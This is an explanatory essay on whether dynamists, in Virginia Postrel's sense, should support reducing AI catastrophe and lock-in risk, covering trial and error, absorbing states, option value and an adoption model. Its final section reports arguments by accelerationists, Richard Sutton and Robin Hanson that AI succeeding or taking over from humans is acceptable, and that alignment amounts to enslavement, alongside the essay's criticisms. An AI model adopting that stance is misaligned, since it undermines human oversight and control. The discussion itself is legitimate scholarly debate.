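# AI catastrophe and lock-in as the end of an open-ended future

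## Dynamism, stasis and what an open-ended future means

In political argument, dynamism means both a society that learns by trial and error and the outlook that favours such a society. The American journalist Virginia Postrel gave the word this meaning in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. She contrasted it with stasis, a regulated, engineered world that values stability and control. Many people who share her outlook oppose regulating artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect regulators to impose one answer on everyone too early, when experimentation would find a better one.

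One argument for reducing AI risk appeals to these dynamists' own values. AI might contribute to human extinction, help a dictatorship last indefinitely, or permanently fix one set of values in place. Any of these would end trial and error more thoroughly than a licensing office could, so dynamists have reason to want the risks reduced. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what they want to protect when they speak of an "open-ended future", a phrase that is less clear than it looks.

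### Postrel's contrast

Postrel's first chapter opens with the first 1995 episode of *Crossfire*, a CNN show that set left against right. The producers put Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against new technologies, on the left of the screen and the conservative host Pat Buchanan on the right. Both men thought the high-tech economy was destroying jobs and wanted government to bring back an older world of work. Postrel concluded that people's views about the future now divided them into supporters of stasis and supporters of dynamism, rather than into left and right.

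Among the supporters of stasis, or "stasists", she distinguishes reactionaries from technocrats. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore a past, real or imagined, and keep it from changing. Technocrats want control, and favour progress as long as it follows a plan that covers everyone. If air bags suit some drivers, for example, technocrats require them in every car and allow exceptions only for approved reasons. In a later interview with Aaron Ross Powell, *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?*, Postrel called technocratic thinking the norm in democratic politics. She said technocrats in some ways decide who wins, because reactionaries and dynamists both need them as allies.

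The book's introduction is about Disneyland. In the late 1950s admirers held up the park as a model for real cities, and the novelist Ray Bradbury suggested that Walt Disney run for mayor of Los Angeles. Yet the company had to keep rebuilding Tomorrowland, its depiction of the future, and opened the third major version in May 1998. Visitors could stay away if they found it dull or dated, and the managers kept learning what visitors liked. In 1987 they added a *Star Wars* ride, though the film was not Disney's. Even with complete control of the park, the company could not make one picture of the future last. Postrel adds that rules that suit a theme park need not suit anyone outside it.

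She does not answer the planners with a better plan of her own, partly because everyone would have to live with whichever plan won. Stasists can unite against change but cannot agree on the finished world that should replace it. Buchanan wanted the industrial workers' neighbourhoods of his youth back, while the environmentalist Kirkpatrick Sale condemned industry and cities altogether. Dynamists need to agree only on a process, so they can go on wanting incompatible things.

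A finished world would also disappoint the people who designed it, as Postrel told Geoff Kabaservice in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (2025). She credited the engineer Henry Petroski with the idea that "form follows failure", meaning that as soon as people have something, such as a tool, an institution or a recipe, they see what is wrong with it and want to fix it. She drew on the economist Paul Romer to argue that they will not, in practice, run out of possible improvements, because they can recombine existing ideas and materials in so many ways.

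She told Powell that some reviewers had misread her as praising change for its own sake. Many experiments turn out badly, she said, which is why a dynamic society needs criticism and competition. Powell, who had just moved his family from Washington to Colorado, objected that uprooting is miserable and that most people want tomorrow to look roughly like today. She replied that good rules let people commit themselves to a marriage, a contract or a town, but that one person's stability is often an obstacle to somebody else's plans. For example, homeowners in Los Angeles who block new building preserve their street, but their children can't afford to stay and their grandchildren grow up in Texas.

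Dynamists in Postrel's sense accept rules, and she says she is no anarchist. She wants a few general rules that seldom change and, beneath them, many narrower rules that compete and that people can leave. Her book lists five features of dynamist rules, which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) quotes in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge. They apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, they allow commitments that others can understand and enforce, and they protect criticism, competition and feedback. They also provide a framework within which people can set up narrower, rival frameworks. Much of government fits that description. Postrel mentioned a carbon tax to Kabaservice as a way for the state to act through prices. She also distinguished her use of "dynamism" from "American dynamism", a label that the investment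 firm Andreessen Horowitz has made popular for technology that serves defence and law enforcement.

### How trial and error is supposed to work

Much of the case for many uncoordinated attempts over one careful plan comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper.

Hayek argued in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who know a particular machine, street or customer, and that much of it quickly goes out of date. In his example, a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, and the price rises. Manufacturers who know nothing of the cause use less tin, some by switching to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. The whole economy adjusts although hardly anyone knows why. A planner who wanted the same result would first have to gather all those facts. Some of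 this knowledge can't be written down because it consists of skill and habit; the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, another of Postrel's sources, called it tacit knowledge. According to Knowledge Problem's 2024 essay *Progress and Its Enemies*, Postrel extends the point from prices to technology, arguing that no single authority should decide which experiments go ahead, because none can know what people need and what a new technique can do.

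Hayek's argument is strongest when someone already knows the relevant facts, and it is less helpful for a danger that nobody has yet encountered.

Popper was more concerned with what happens after a trial. He held that a scientific theory is a conjecture that no amount of evidence can prove but a good test can refute. He applied this idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a title that Postrel's echoes. A policy is a guess about what will happen if people act in a certain way, and it will have unintended effects. Reformers should therefore change one institution at a time, look hard for signs of failure and keep the ability to reverse the change. If they remake a whole society at once, they cannot tell which change did the damage. He valued elections for a similar reason. Voters may well choose badly, but they can remove a bad government without bloodshed.

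These two arguments differ somewhat on who should experiment. Popper's reformer could be a ministry, provided that it listens to complaints and reverses itself. Hayek would object that the ministry lacks the knowledge to pick the right experiment. Postrel, like Hayek, wants many experimenters, and she also wants critics who can ensure that failures have consequences.

Disneyland's Autopia ride is a small example of a failure that taught something. Walt Disney planned it as a way for children to learn the rules of the road in miniature cars. The children turned it into a demolition derby and smashed all but six of the thirty-six cars, and the park then remodelled the ride to keep the cars in their lanes. Disney had not foreseen this, even though he knew a great deal about entertaining children. Anyone else who thought of giving children cars to drive could now learn from his failure without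 repeating it.

The company learned from this failure without great loss because of conditions that do not hold everywhere. The damage showed quickly, had an obvious cause and stayed inside one ride. The company had a motive to respond, since its customers could go elsewhere. Even after all thirty cars were wrecked, the park still had the staff and money to rebuild. Accounts of trial and error often rely on conditions like these without stating them.

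### Four things "open-ended" can mean

In Postrel's book the word "open-ended" does several jobs at once. That did little harm in a discussion of America in 1998, where the various kinds of openness came more or less as a package. They are still different things:

1. Many possible outcomes. Seen from today, the future could turn out in very different ways.
2. Continuing invention. New techniques, products, ideas and forms of art keep appearing.
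3. Dissent and exit. People can criticise the prevailing arrangements, try to live by others, and leave.
4. Correction. When a society makes a mistake, somebody can notice it and has the power to repair it.

The Soviet Union had some of these without the others. It was inventive in rocketry, and in 1957 its engineers put the first artificial satellite into orbit. But it also imprisoned critics and stopped most citizens from leaving. From 1948 its official biology was that of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and scientists who disagreed lost their posts. Rocket designers saw their failures directly and were free to work out the causes. When crops failed, officials could blame the weather or saboteurs, and biologists who knew better had good reason to keep quiet. The state dropped Lysenko's doctrine only in the mid-1960s, after a change of leader. Invention therefore continued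 without dissent, and so did the correction of errors, though correction was slow and depended on the rulers.

Other combinations are easy to find. Amish communities in Pennsylvania restrict new machinery, so they invent little themselves, but their members can leave to live in the more inventive society around them. If two generals tossed a coin for the permanent rule of a nation, the outcome would be open until the coin landed, but that uncertainty would not give citizens any more power to change the result afterwards. Correction can even reduce variety, because societies that were very good at repairing their mistakes might end up much alike despite starting from quite different points.

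Postrel herself emphasises correction. She defines dynamism as "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation", which is narrower than change, and she described it to Kabaservice as a form of liberalism that puts learning at the centre, where other liberals put justice or freedom. On that view, invention provides the trials, and dissent and exit provide much of the feedback. Invention, dissent and exit can also be valued for their own sake. Postrel delights in creativity for itself, and a dynamist who cares most about liberty would put dissent and exit first.

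She sorts her readers partly by asking whether they see mistakes as "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". She treats the answer as a sign of a person's outlook, but whether a particular mistake can be corrected is also a question of fact, and an optimist can get it wrong.

### Terms from the debate about AI

Postrel's book ends with her historical worst case, China, which fell from world leader to backwater over a few centuries as its bureaucracy came to dominate, according to a review in CEI's *Enemies of the Stasis*. That stagnation was very long, but it ended. Writers on AI risk use separate terms for losses that might be permanent.

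An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change, such as a regime or the values of everyone who holds power. Locking in those values is called value lock-in. Lock-in is not necessarily bad, since a permanent end to slavery would qualify. Other things can also keep changing after lock-in. For example, there could be rapid invention under a locked-in regime.

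Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. The strict one used here is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, doubted that the concept is well defined. He accepts that AI can be very powerful but sees a continuum, with no single moment when AGI arrives. A strict definition does not remove that difficulty, because systems that fall short on a few tasks could matter nearly as much.

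### What Postrel has said about AI

Postrel discussed AI's effects on work with Brink Lindsey in August 2026, in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*. AI had not come up in her 2025 conversation with Kabaservice. She expects the effects to be slow and complicated, creating winners and losers without consistently favouring the rich or the poor. She also expects some white-collar work to give way to jobs that need a person to be physically present, such as playing live music or building furniture.

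Lindsey suspected that AI would widen inequality, lifting the people at the top and leaving many others dependent on it. Postrel agreed that low-productivity office jobs are at risk and said she had contempt for some of them, such as churning out press releases. But she pointed to people outside the usual career ladder who enthusiastically use AI tools. A music producer had told her that musicians far from places like Princeton were embracing them, and her nephew uses AI to run his furniture and contracting business.

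She thinks the public is pessimistic because most people are afraid of losing the income that pays the mortgage, though intellectuals may dread a life without purposeful work. In her view, the press makes the mood worse because journalists have watched the internet destroy their colleagues' jobs for 25 years or more. She suggests that if AI had arrived around 1970, Americans would have judged it by their memory of post-war growth.

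Her other recent writing on AI is also about concrete, practical matters. In February 2026 Postrel published a newsletter post about early adopters who use AI to scam authors, and Reason's *Virginia Postrel* page lists a 2024 article on AI in the teaching and study of history. In the conversation with Lindsey she did not discuss extinction, lock-in or how governments should regulate AI. People who apply her contrast to those questions, as Toner does, are extending it, and Postrel might not agree with them.

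## The argument, and why some errors end all learning

Toner applies Postrel's contrast to AI partly to answer critics who often call AI safety researchers anti-technology or unable to tolerate any risk. The researchers she knows are mostly enthusiastic early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks the critics are really reacting to the stasism in some of the field's proposals.

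### Toner's essay and Manheim's reply

Most of her examples involve control from a single centre. People in AI safety long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and perhaps ideally only one. They reasoned that a handful of developers could coordinate more easily if they came close to AGI before solving alignment. Others wanted to keep most people from having the most dangerous capabilities. In 2023 some of them pushed for government licences to train the most capable models. Toner helped organise two workshops on licensing that August, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She also dislikes asking people for their "theory of victory". Most of the answers she has heard end with one project building AGI and put off the question of what happens next. The most stasist item on her list is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers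 worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions.

The dangers are still real, and she uses the same contrast to argue that dynamists should worry about them too. Catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI that pursues goals nobody intended, could be "game over for dynamism". She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so a lively economy of machines would not make up for losing it. But she also says that preventing these catastrophes by massively concentrating power would not count as success. People would still have to find an arrangement that allows decentralised experiments, and she expects it to differ from today's democracies about as much as those differ from feudalism.

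Toner admits she has few solutions. She likes transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, and open models with some "precautionary friction" before the release of the most advanced ones. She mainly wants people to be able to call a safety proposal stasist without denying the danger behind it.

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, largely agreed with her but thought that arguments about progress lump two different things together. Houses, ports and power stations change the world in fairly predictable ways, and he wants far fewer obstacles to building them. AI and engineered organisms, however, may change what everybody's choices lead to. Manheim uses game theory to explain the difference: players can learn to cooperate in a game of chance if the rules stay the same for long enough, but if the rules keep changing, they can't tell which game they are in.

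On Manheim's account, very fast change can therefore damage the institutions that dynamists rely on. Postrel wants lasting commitments and many competing sets of narrow rules, and both take time to grow. An insurer, for instance, needs several years of claims to price a new kind of accident, and those records are of little use if the technology has completely changed by then. Manheim wants societies to build smarter-than-human AI only if they collectively choose to, which is different from asking them to plan better. He would not apply this requirement to bridges or warehouses.

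Manheim's reply gives dynamists a reason for caution that does not depend on any permanent loss, but it is also harder to limit. He draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, which warned in 1970, before most people had seen a computer, that change was coming too fast for them to cope. Postrel could fairly answer that people adapted. An argument about permanent losses has to prove more, but pointing out that people adapted does not refute it.

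### The argument in four premises

Toner does not set out her reasoning formally. One way to do so is this:

1. Open-ended progress is valuable because people can correct their mistakes.
2. Human extinction, stable totalitarianism and value lock-in would each end correction for good. (Stable totalitarianism is total political control that could last indefinitely because nothing inside or outside the regime can bring it down.)
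3. AI makes at least one of these outcomes likely enough to matter, and people can act to lower the chance.
4. Regulation ordinarily costs less than any of these outcomes, and governments can undo it.

Therefore dynamists have reason to support measures that reduce the risk.

The conclusion does not favour any particular law, and it would not support a licensing rule that did nothing to lower the risk. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely can reject premise 3 while accepting the other three.

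Premise 1 takes "open-ended" to mean that people can notice and repair mistakes. A dynamist who cares mainly about invention would lose everything through extinction, but perhaps much less through a locked-in regime where invention continued. The premise also rules out some safety measures. If progress is valuable because people can correct mistakes, a measure that permanently removed their power to correct it would fail for the same reason as the disasters. Anyone who accepts premise 1 should therefore also accept Toner's warning about concentrated power.

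### Mistakes that leave nobody to learn

The link between survival and learning is central to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argues that long experience of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl, the world wars, influenza and AIDS has shaped the ways people cope with danger. But an existential catastrophe has never happened, and by definition humanity would not recover from one. He therefore says that people cannot approach such risks by trial and error and have to foresee them, act beforehand and accept the cost. A disaster is existential, in his terms, only if the harm is permanent, so even a Nazi-style empire would count as endurable if it lasted only a decade.

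Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the atomic bomb test of July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying it, so they calculated whether burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could replace it, and concluded that it would. Later physics confirmed that the atmosphere was never in danger. Bostrom still counts the test as having been a risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

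The same case suggests that his claim about learning needs a qualification. Nobody can learn from a fatal error after making it, but people can learn a good deal about fatal errors in advance, from theory and from smaller events of the same kind. Bostrom says that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to see how much the impact would change its orbit. This was trial and error on a hazard that, at full size, would allow no second attempt. It worked because a small asteroid obeys the same mechanics as a large one. Nobody yet knows how well the behaviour of today's AI systems predicts that of much more powerful ones, and Bostrom thought most of the gravest risks had no precedent.

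The Oxford physicist David Deutsch asks in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow (the passage is quoted on the website Quotewise). He explained the idea to the writer Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), which is Harris's work. Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, extends Popper's view of scientific theories to all knowledge, including moral knowledge, and concludes that the means of improving beliefs matter more than any single belief. An institution that suppresses the growth of moral knowledge could be right only if it already had the final truth.

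Suppose a government happens to be right about every policy it has, and jails its critics. Its policies do no harm at first, but when circumstances change and one of them becomes harmful, the people who would have noticed are in prison. Under Deutsch's rule, that government is already wrong to jail them before the harm appears, and the rule supports premise 1 more strongly than a general liking for progress would. But it does not settle how to compare a small but certain loss of criticism today with a small chance of losing everything later. A regulator who silences a few researchers and a company that gambles with everyone's lives both break the rule to some degree.

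Deutsch would probably not accept premise 3 in its usual form. He told Harris that the dangers people can reasonably expect from AI are ones they have to guard against anyway, and he worried that a "misguided prohibition" might stifle AI. He doubted, in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, that humans currently have the technology to end civilisation even if they tried, because there would be survivors who would resolve never to do it again. But he does not think survival is guaranteed. He compared people in the West, in his conversation with Harris, to passengers on a submarine who believe they are in a motorboat and are about to open the hatches for a nicer view.

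Deutsch's answer on dangerous biology is closer to the safety researchers' position than his general optimism suggests. Patel asked whether scientists should stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Deutsch said no, but added that it might be reasonable to find out how to make laboratories more secure before doing those experiments. When Patel pressed him, he agreed that a halt until laboratories met a certain standard would be reasonable in principle, although he suspected that the halt would be unnecessary and the standard wrong. He treats this as a question of which knowledge to seek first. A dynamist can accept such a delay as long as someone uses the time to learn.

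### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent much of his career arguing that such caution can make people less safe. He made the case in Wildavsky (1979), *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. He wrote that if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, nobody can do anything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of most machines are unreliable. Engineers find the faults through use and remove them, so a ban on the first model also prevents the safer one that would have followed. Choosing to do nothing also carries dangers.

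Wildavsky developed this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he described trial and error as courting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones. Adam Thierer, the libertarian policy analyst who recommended Postrel's book to Toner, quotes a passage from it in a comment on Jason Crawford's draft essay *Towards a philosophy of safety*. In that passage, Wildavsky argues that if new things cost more to try, people will depart less often from past practice, and existing hazards will go on doing harm that a new technique might have prevented. Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, replied that he largely agreed, except on existential risk, where "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes".

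Wildavsky allowed for something similar. He thought a society needed both anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, and resilience, the capacity to overcome the unexpected after it has happened. His letter recommends guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner considered a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. They wrote that people in that position would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

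His argument about learning therefore does not apply to errors that nobody survives, because someone must be alive to build the safer second model. Other parts of his case still apply. He pointed out that people can imagine endless evils, while comparatively few have happened. A society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to deal with a surprise. It also pushes decisions into large organisations, which tend to respond to trouble in a uniform way that may be wrong. So anyone who wants an exception for AI has to show that it is among the few dangers that warrant one.

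Precautions can also raise the risk of some other catastrophe. Whatever protection people have against asteroids, for example, comes from wealth and technology, which grew through trial and error. Deutsch told Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have finished off humanity at any time in the past two million years or so, but that today it would only mean higher taxes. That overstates our protection, since nobody has ever deflected anything close to that size. If slower AI development also slowed work on vaccines, we would have to count the pandemics those vaccines might have stopped as a risk of the delay. To judge a precaution, we need to compare the total risk of ruin with it and without it.

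### Absorbing states

In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Extinction is the clearest case. If the risk of entering such a state is *p* every year, independent of other years, the chance of having avoided it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance that the future is still open is about 90% after a century and about 37% after a thousand years. With a yearly risk of 1%, it is about 37% after a century and about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years.

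People routinely accept risks of 1% a year in other settings, but a risk of lock-in differs in what happens afterwards. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of falling under a government that forbids all criticism, and then a 5% chance each year of getting out. Over a very long time, it will be open to criticism for five years in every six. If the chance of escape falls to 0.1% a year, it will be open for only about one year in eleven. If escape is impossible, the share of time it is open falls towards zero for any constant yearly risk above zero.

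The middle case shows that "for good" in premise 2 is stricter than the argument needs. A regime that lasts a thousand years on average does not end correction for good, but for everyone alive it effectively does. A stagnation like China's, backed by better tools of control, could do most of the same damage without being permanent.

The assumption of a constant risk is more doubtful. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every twenty years, the chance of never entering the absorbing state is about 75%. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% gives worse odds over any period longer than about 290 years. A society can therefore survive a dangerous period if people reduce the danger quickly enough, which requires them to find out what is dangerous and do something about it.

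Deutsch expects that to happen. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from a jar, where drawing a black ball would be fatal. In reply, Deutsch told Patel that every white ball reduces the number of black ones still in the jar. He granted that this is not a law of nature. Antibiotics removed some dangers, but nuclear weapons added one. Humanity's survival so far does not show that the risk has been low, because only survivors can look back and be reassured.

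### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently worked out why it can be better to postpone a decision that nobody can reverse. Arrow and Fisher studied the development of natural areas. A developer who cuts down a forest this year can't undo that after learning that the forest was worth more, whereas waiting a year leaves both choices open. Keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. It exists even for people who don't mind risk and care only about the average outcome.

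A small example shows where the value comes from. A new technology would yield 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that using it at all would cause an irreversible loss of 200. Using it from the start brings in 20 and has an expected loss of 20, so its expected value is 0. Now suppose that waiting one period would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Nine times out of ten, people would find that it is safe and earn 10 in the second period. Otherwise they would not use it, so the expected value of waiting is 9.

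| | Use it now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible, and waiting shows whether it will occur | 0 | 9 |
| Harm can be stopped after one period, at a loss of 20 | 17 | 9 |
| Harm is irreversible, and waiting teaches nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, people who start at once earn 20 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, they earn 10 in the first period, lose 20 and stop. The average is 17, so starting at once is much better than waiting. This is the world Postrel and Wildavsky usually have in mind, where a failure does some harm and people then fix it. In the third row, people know no more in the second period than they did in the first. Using the technology then would be worth 10 minus 20, so nobody should use it, and waiting has gained them nothing.

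Partial knowledge may not be enough. Suppose researchers use the first period to develop a test that catches half of the dangerous cases and never gives a false alarm. There is still a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous and passes the test, so using it has an expected loss of 10, against an expected gain of 9.5. The technology is still not worth using, so the test has not helped. A test that catches 80% makes waiting worth 5.8. People who call for a pause should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn during it, and how reliable that knowledge would be.

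Dynamists will object that people usually learn about a technology by using it. A local trial may then be the best course. Suppose a tenth of the economy uses the technology in the first period, and this reveals whether it is dangerous. If the damage is also limited to a tenth, the trial yields 1, has an expected loss of 2, and allows an expected gain of 9 in the second period, for a total value of 8. But if even a small trial can cause the full loss of 200, its value is −10, and people would do better never to begin. Disney's damaged Autopia cars were a contained trial. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether its worst failures would also be contained.

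This example assumes that one person controls the decision. If several companies or countries are developing the technology, one that waits may lose its share of the gains without preventing the risk, because another takes it anyway.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each of its many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one, and the new one improves faster. But the new technology may also lead to a disaster, in which people discover that it has many harmful uses. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one will, its timing is random, so each year without a disaster makes a future one a little less likely.

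When the disaster strikes, each sector that has adopted the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because more capable tools do more harm when misused. With some probability, the sector also can't switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools that can't drop chatbots they have come to depend on, even once it is clear that students are learning less. They focus on cases where the damage after a disaster outweighs the benefit, so every sector that can switch back should.

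A planner who wants the highest expected output, net of damage, should let a sector adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ how much damage it would do there. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive, η the chance of being unable to switch back, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The left side is this year's gain from using the new technology. The right side is the chance of getting stuck with it this year, multiplied by the resulting loss.

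Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old technology produces 1 a year in some sector and the new one 2, with damage of 4 a year after a disaster. The two technologies grow by 2% and 4% a year, and the discount rate is 6%. A sector that gets stuck gives up the old technology's future output, worth 25 today, and suffers net damage worth 100, for a total loss of 125. If there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, and the sector would then have a 50% chance of getting stuck, the risk of getting stuck is 1% a year. The expected loss is 1.25, more than the gain of 1 from switching, so the sector should stay with the old technology. About eight years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming from 20% to 10%. With everything else unchanged, the expected loss would fall to about 0.63, and the sector should switch.

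If the new technology grows by 5% a year instead of 4%, the loss from getting stuck is 225, the expected loss rises to about 1.13, and the sector should keep waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. This is because the damage grows along with the technology, and a short delay only slightly reduces a very large long-run gain. Faster improvement can justify faster adoption at first, while the new technology is still pulling ahead of the old one, but not forever. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

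The best path overall is gradual adoption, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and typically speeding up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-made disinformation could ruin a democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

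Restrictions that vary by sector and end as evidence comes in are easier for a dynamist to accept than a general ban. But Hayek would ask how the tax office could know, before any disaster, how much damage one would do in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used.

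That assumption makes waiting look better than Wildavsky would allow. Gans (2024) describes their result as a precautionary motive for delaying AI until people are more confident that it will do no harm. In his own model, learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner and can react to them. If the local trial in the earlier example is a fair guide, the two results are compatible, because faster use helps when failures are visible and limited. Otherwise, delay helps if people can learn in some other way.

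Quiet years are also reassuring only if people would notice a disaster. A slow drift towards a single set of values might go unnoticed, unlike a cyberattack on a power grid, so years of calm would be very weak evidence that no such drift was happening. Extinction also fits the model badly because the model treats damage as lost output, which enough extra growth could always offset. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and point to work by the economist Charles Jones, who in 2023 modelled an AI that speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people in his model should use it depends heavily on how averse they are to risk, and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can benefit them.

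## Extinction and loss of human control

Extinction looks like the easiest case for premise 2, which says that some outcomes would permanently end the correction of mistakes. If every human died and nothing replaced them, invention, dissent and correction would stop at once. Another intelligent species might evolve, but probably not for millions of years, and it couldn't help ours. A dynamist has no reason to dispute any of this.

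AI makes the case harder because the systems that ended human control might carry on afterwards. With people dead or powerless, those systems could go on inventing, competing and splitting into new kinds, and many outcomes would still be possible. If they also criticised one another, left arrangements they disliked and repaired their mistakes, the future would be open-ended in all four senses. Some well-known people in AI think such a future would be acceptable, or better than one run by humans, and several of their reasons sound dynamist.

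### Machines that go on inventing

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from thermodynamics that life arose because matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to extract more. On this view, intelligence and civilisation continue the same process, and people should help it along. Verdon objects to "staying perpetually anchored to the human form", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. Verdon adds that nothing as intelligent as humans would have emerged if earlier species had feared new species branching off from their own.

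Even if the physics is right, it isn't a reason to help. People put out wildfires, even though a wildfire releases energy much faster than a forest does. The evolutionary point is also less comforting than Verdon intends. Humans and chimpanzees split at one of those forks, and chimpanzees now live in the forest that humans have left them.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He argued to Patel that nobody governs humanity as a whole and people do not agree on how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or humans augmented with AI will take over, and he encourages people to be proud of it. Living things copy themselves without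 understanding how they work, whereas AI systems could understand and redesign themselves. Sutton ranks that change with the formation of stars and the origin of life.

Sutton's politics are close to Postrel's. In *The future of AI*, he recommends decentralised cooperation, for AIs as well as people, over centralised control based on fear. He told an audience in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He also finds it rather aggressive to insist that the future must go one's own way, since other people will want something different and will fight over it.

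The last of Sutton's four steps is the most doubtful. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians decided how to use it. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, though Sutton does not show that it must. His conclusion also covers augmented humans, who could still be running their own affairs. His first step should interest dynamists most, because it relies on there being no central control, and they generally want to keep it that way.

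Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but did not share his pride in the outcome. Sutton had said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would hand power to a generation of Nazis because they were kin. He added that a Russian in the 1900s could agree that the tsar was ruling badly and still want to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, giving it good values without planning its life. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but he said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this a very important point.

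The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, makes a more careful case for kinship in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean anything in people that shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, developers are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like friendship, law and liberty, and those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help to build. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that an instinct to fight them because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. He compares this instinct to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home. He also dislikes the demand that AI be fully "aligned", which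 he takes to mean permanently enslaved.

Hanson allows that hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space. But nearly all parents could expect their descendants to be poorly suited to competing with minds that copy themselves in seconds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the rest of the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. People fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be likelier to kill everyone or to pursue worthless goals. Hanson denies both and concludes that the extra fear is mere partiality towards one's own group. Carlsmith points out that this conclusion depends on whether Hanson is right to deny them. An AI could write movingly about friendship without friendship influencing what it does.

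Hanson does not think humans need to die out. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he considers AIs that free themselves but leave other property alone. Because AIs could multiply easily, their wages would stay near subsistence, and humans who owned other assets would do well.

### Does dynamism need people?

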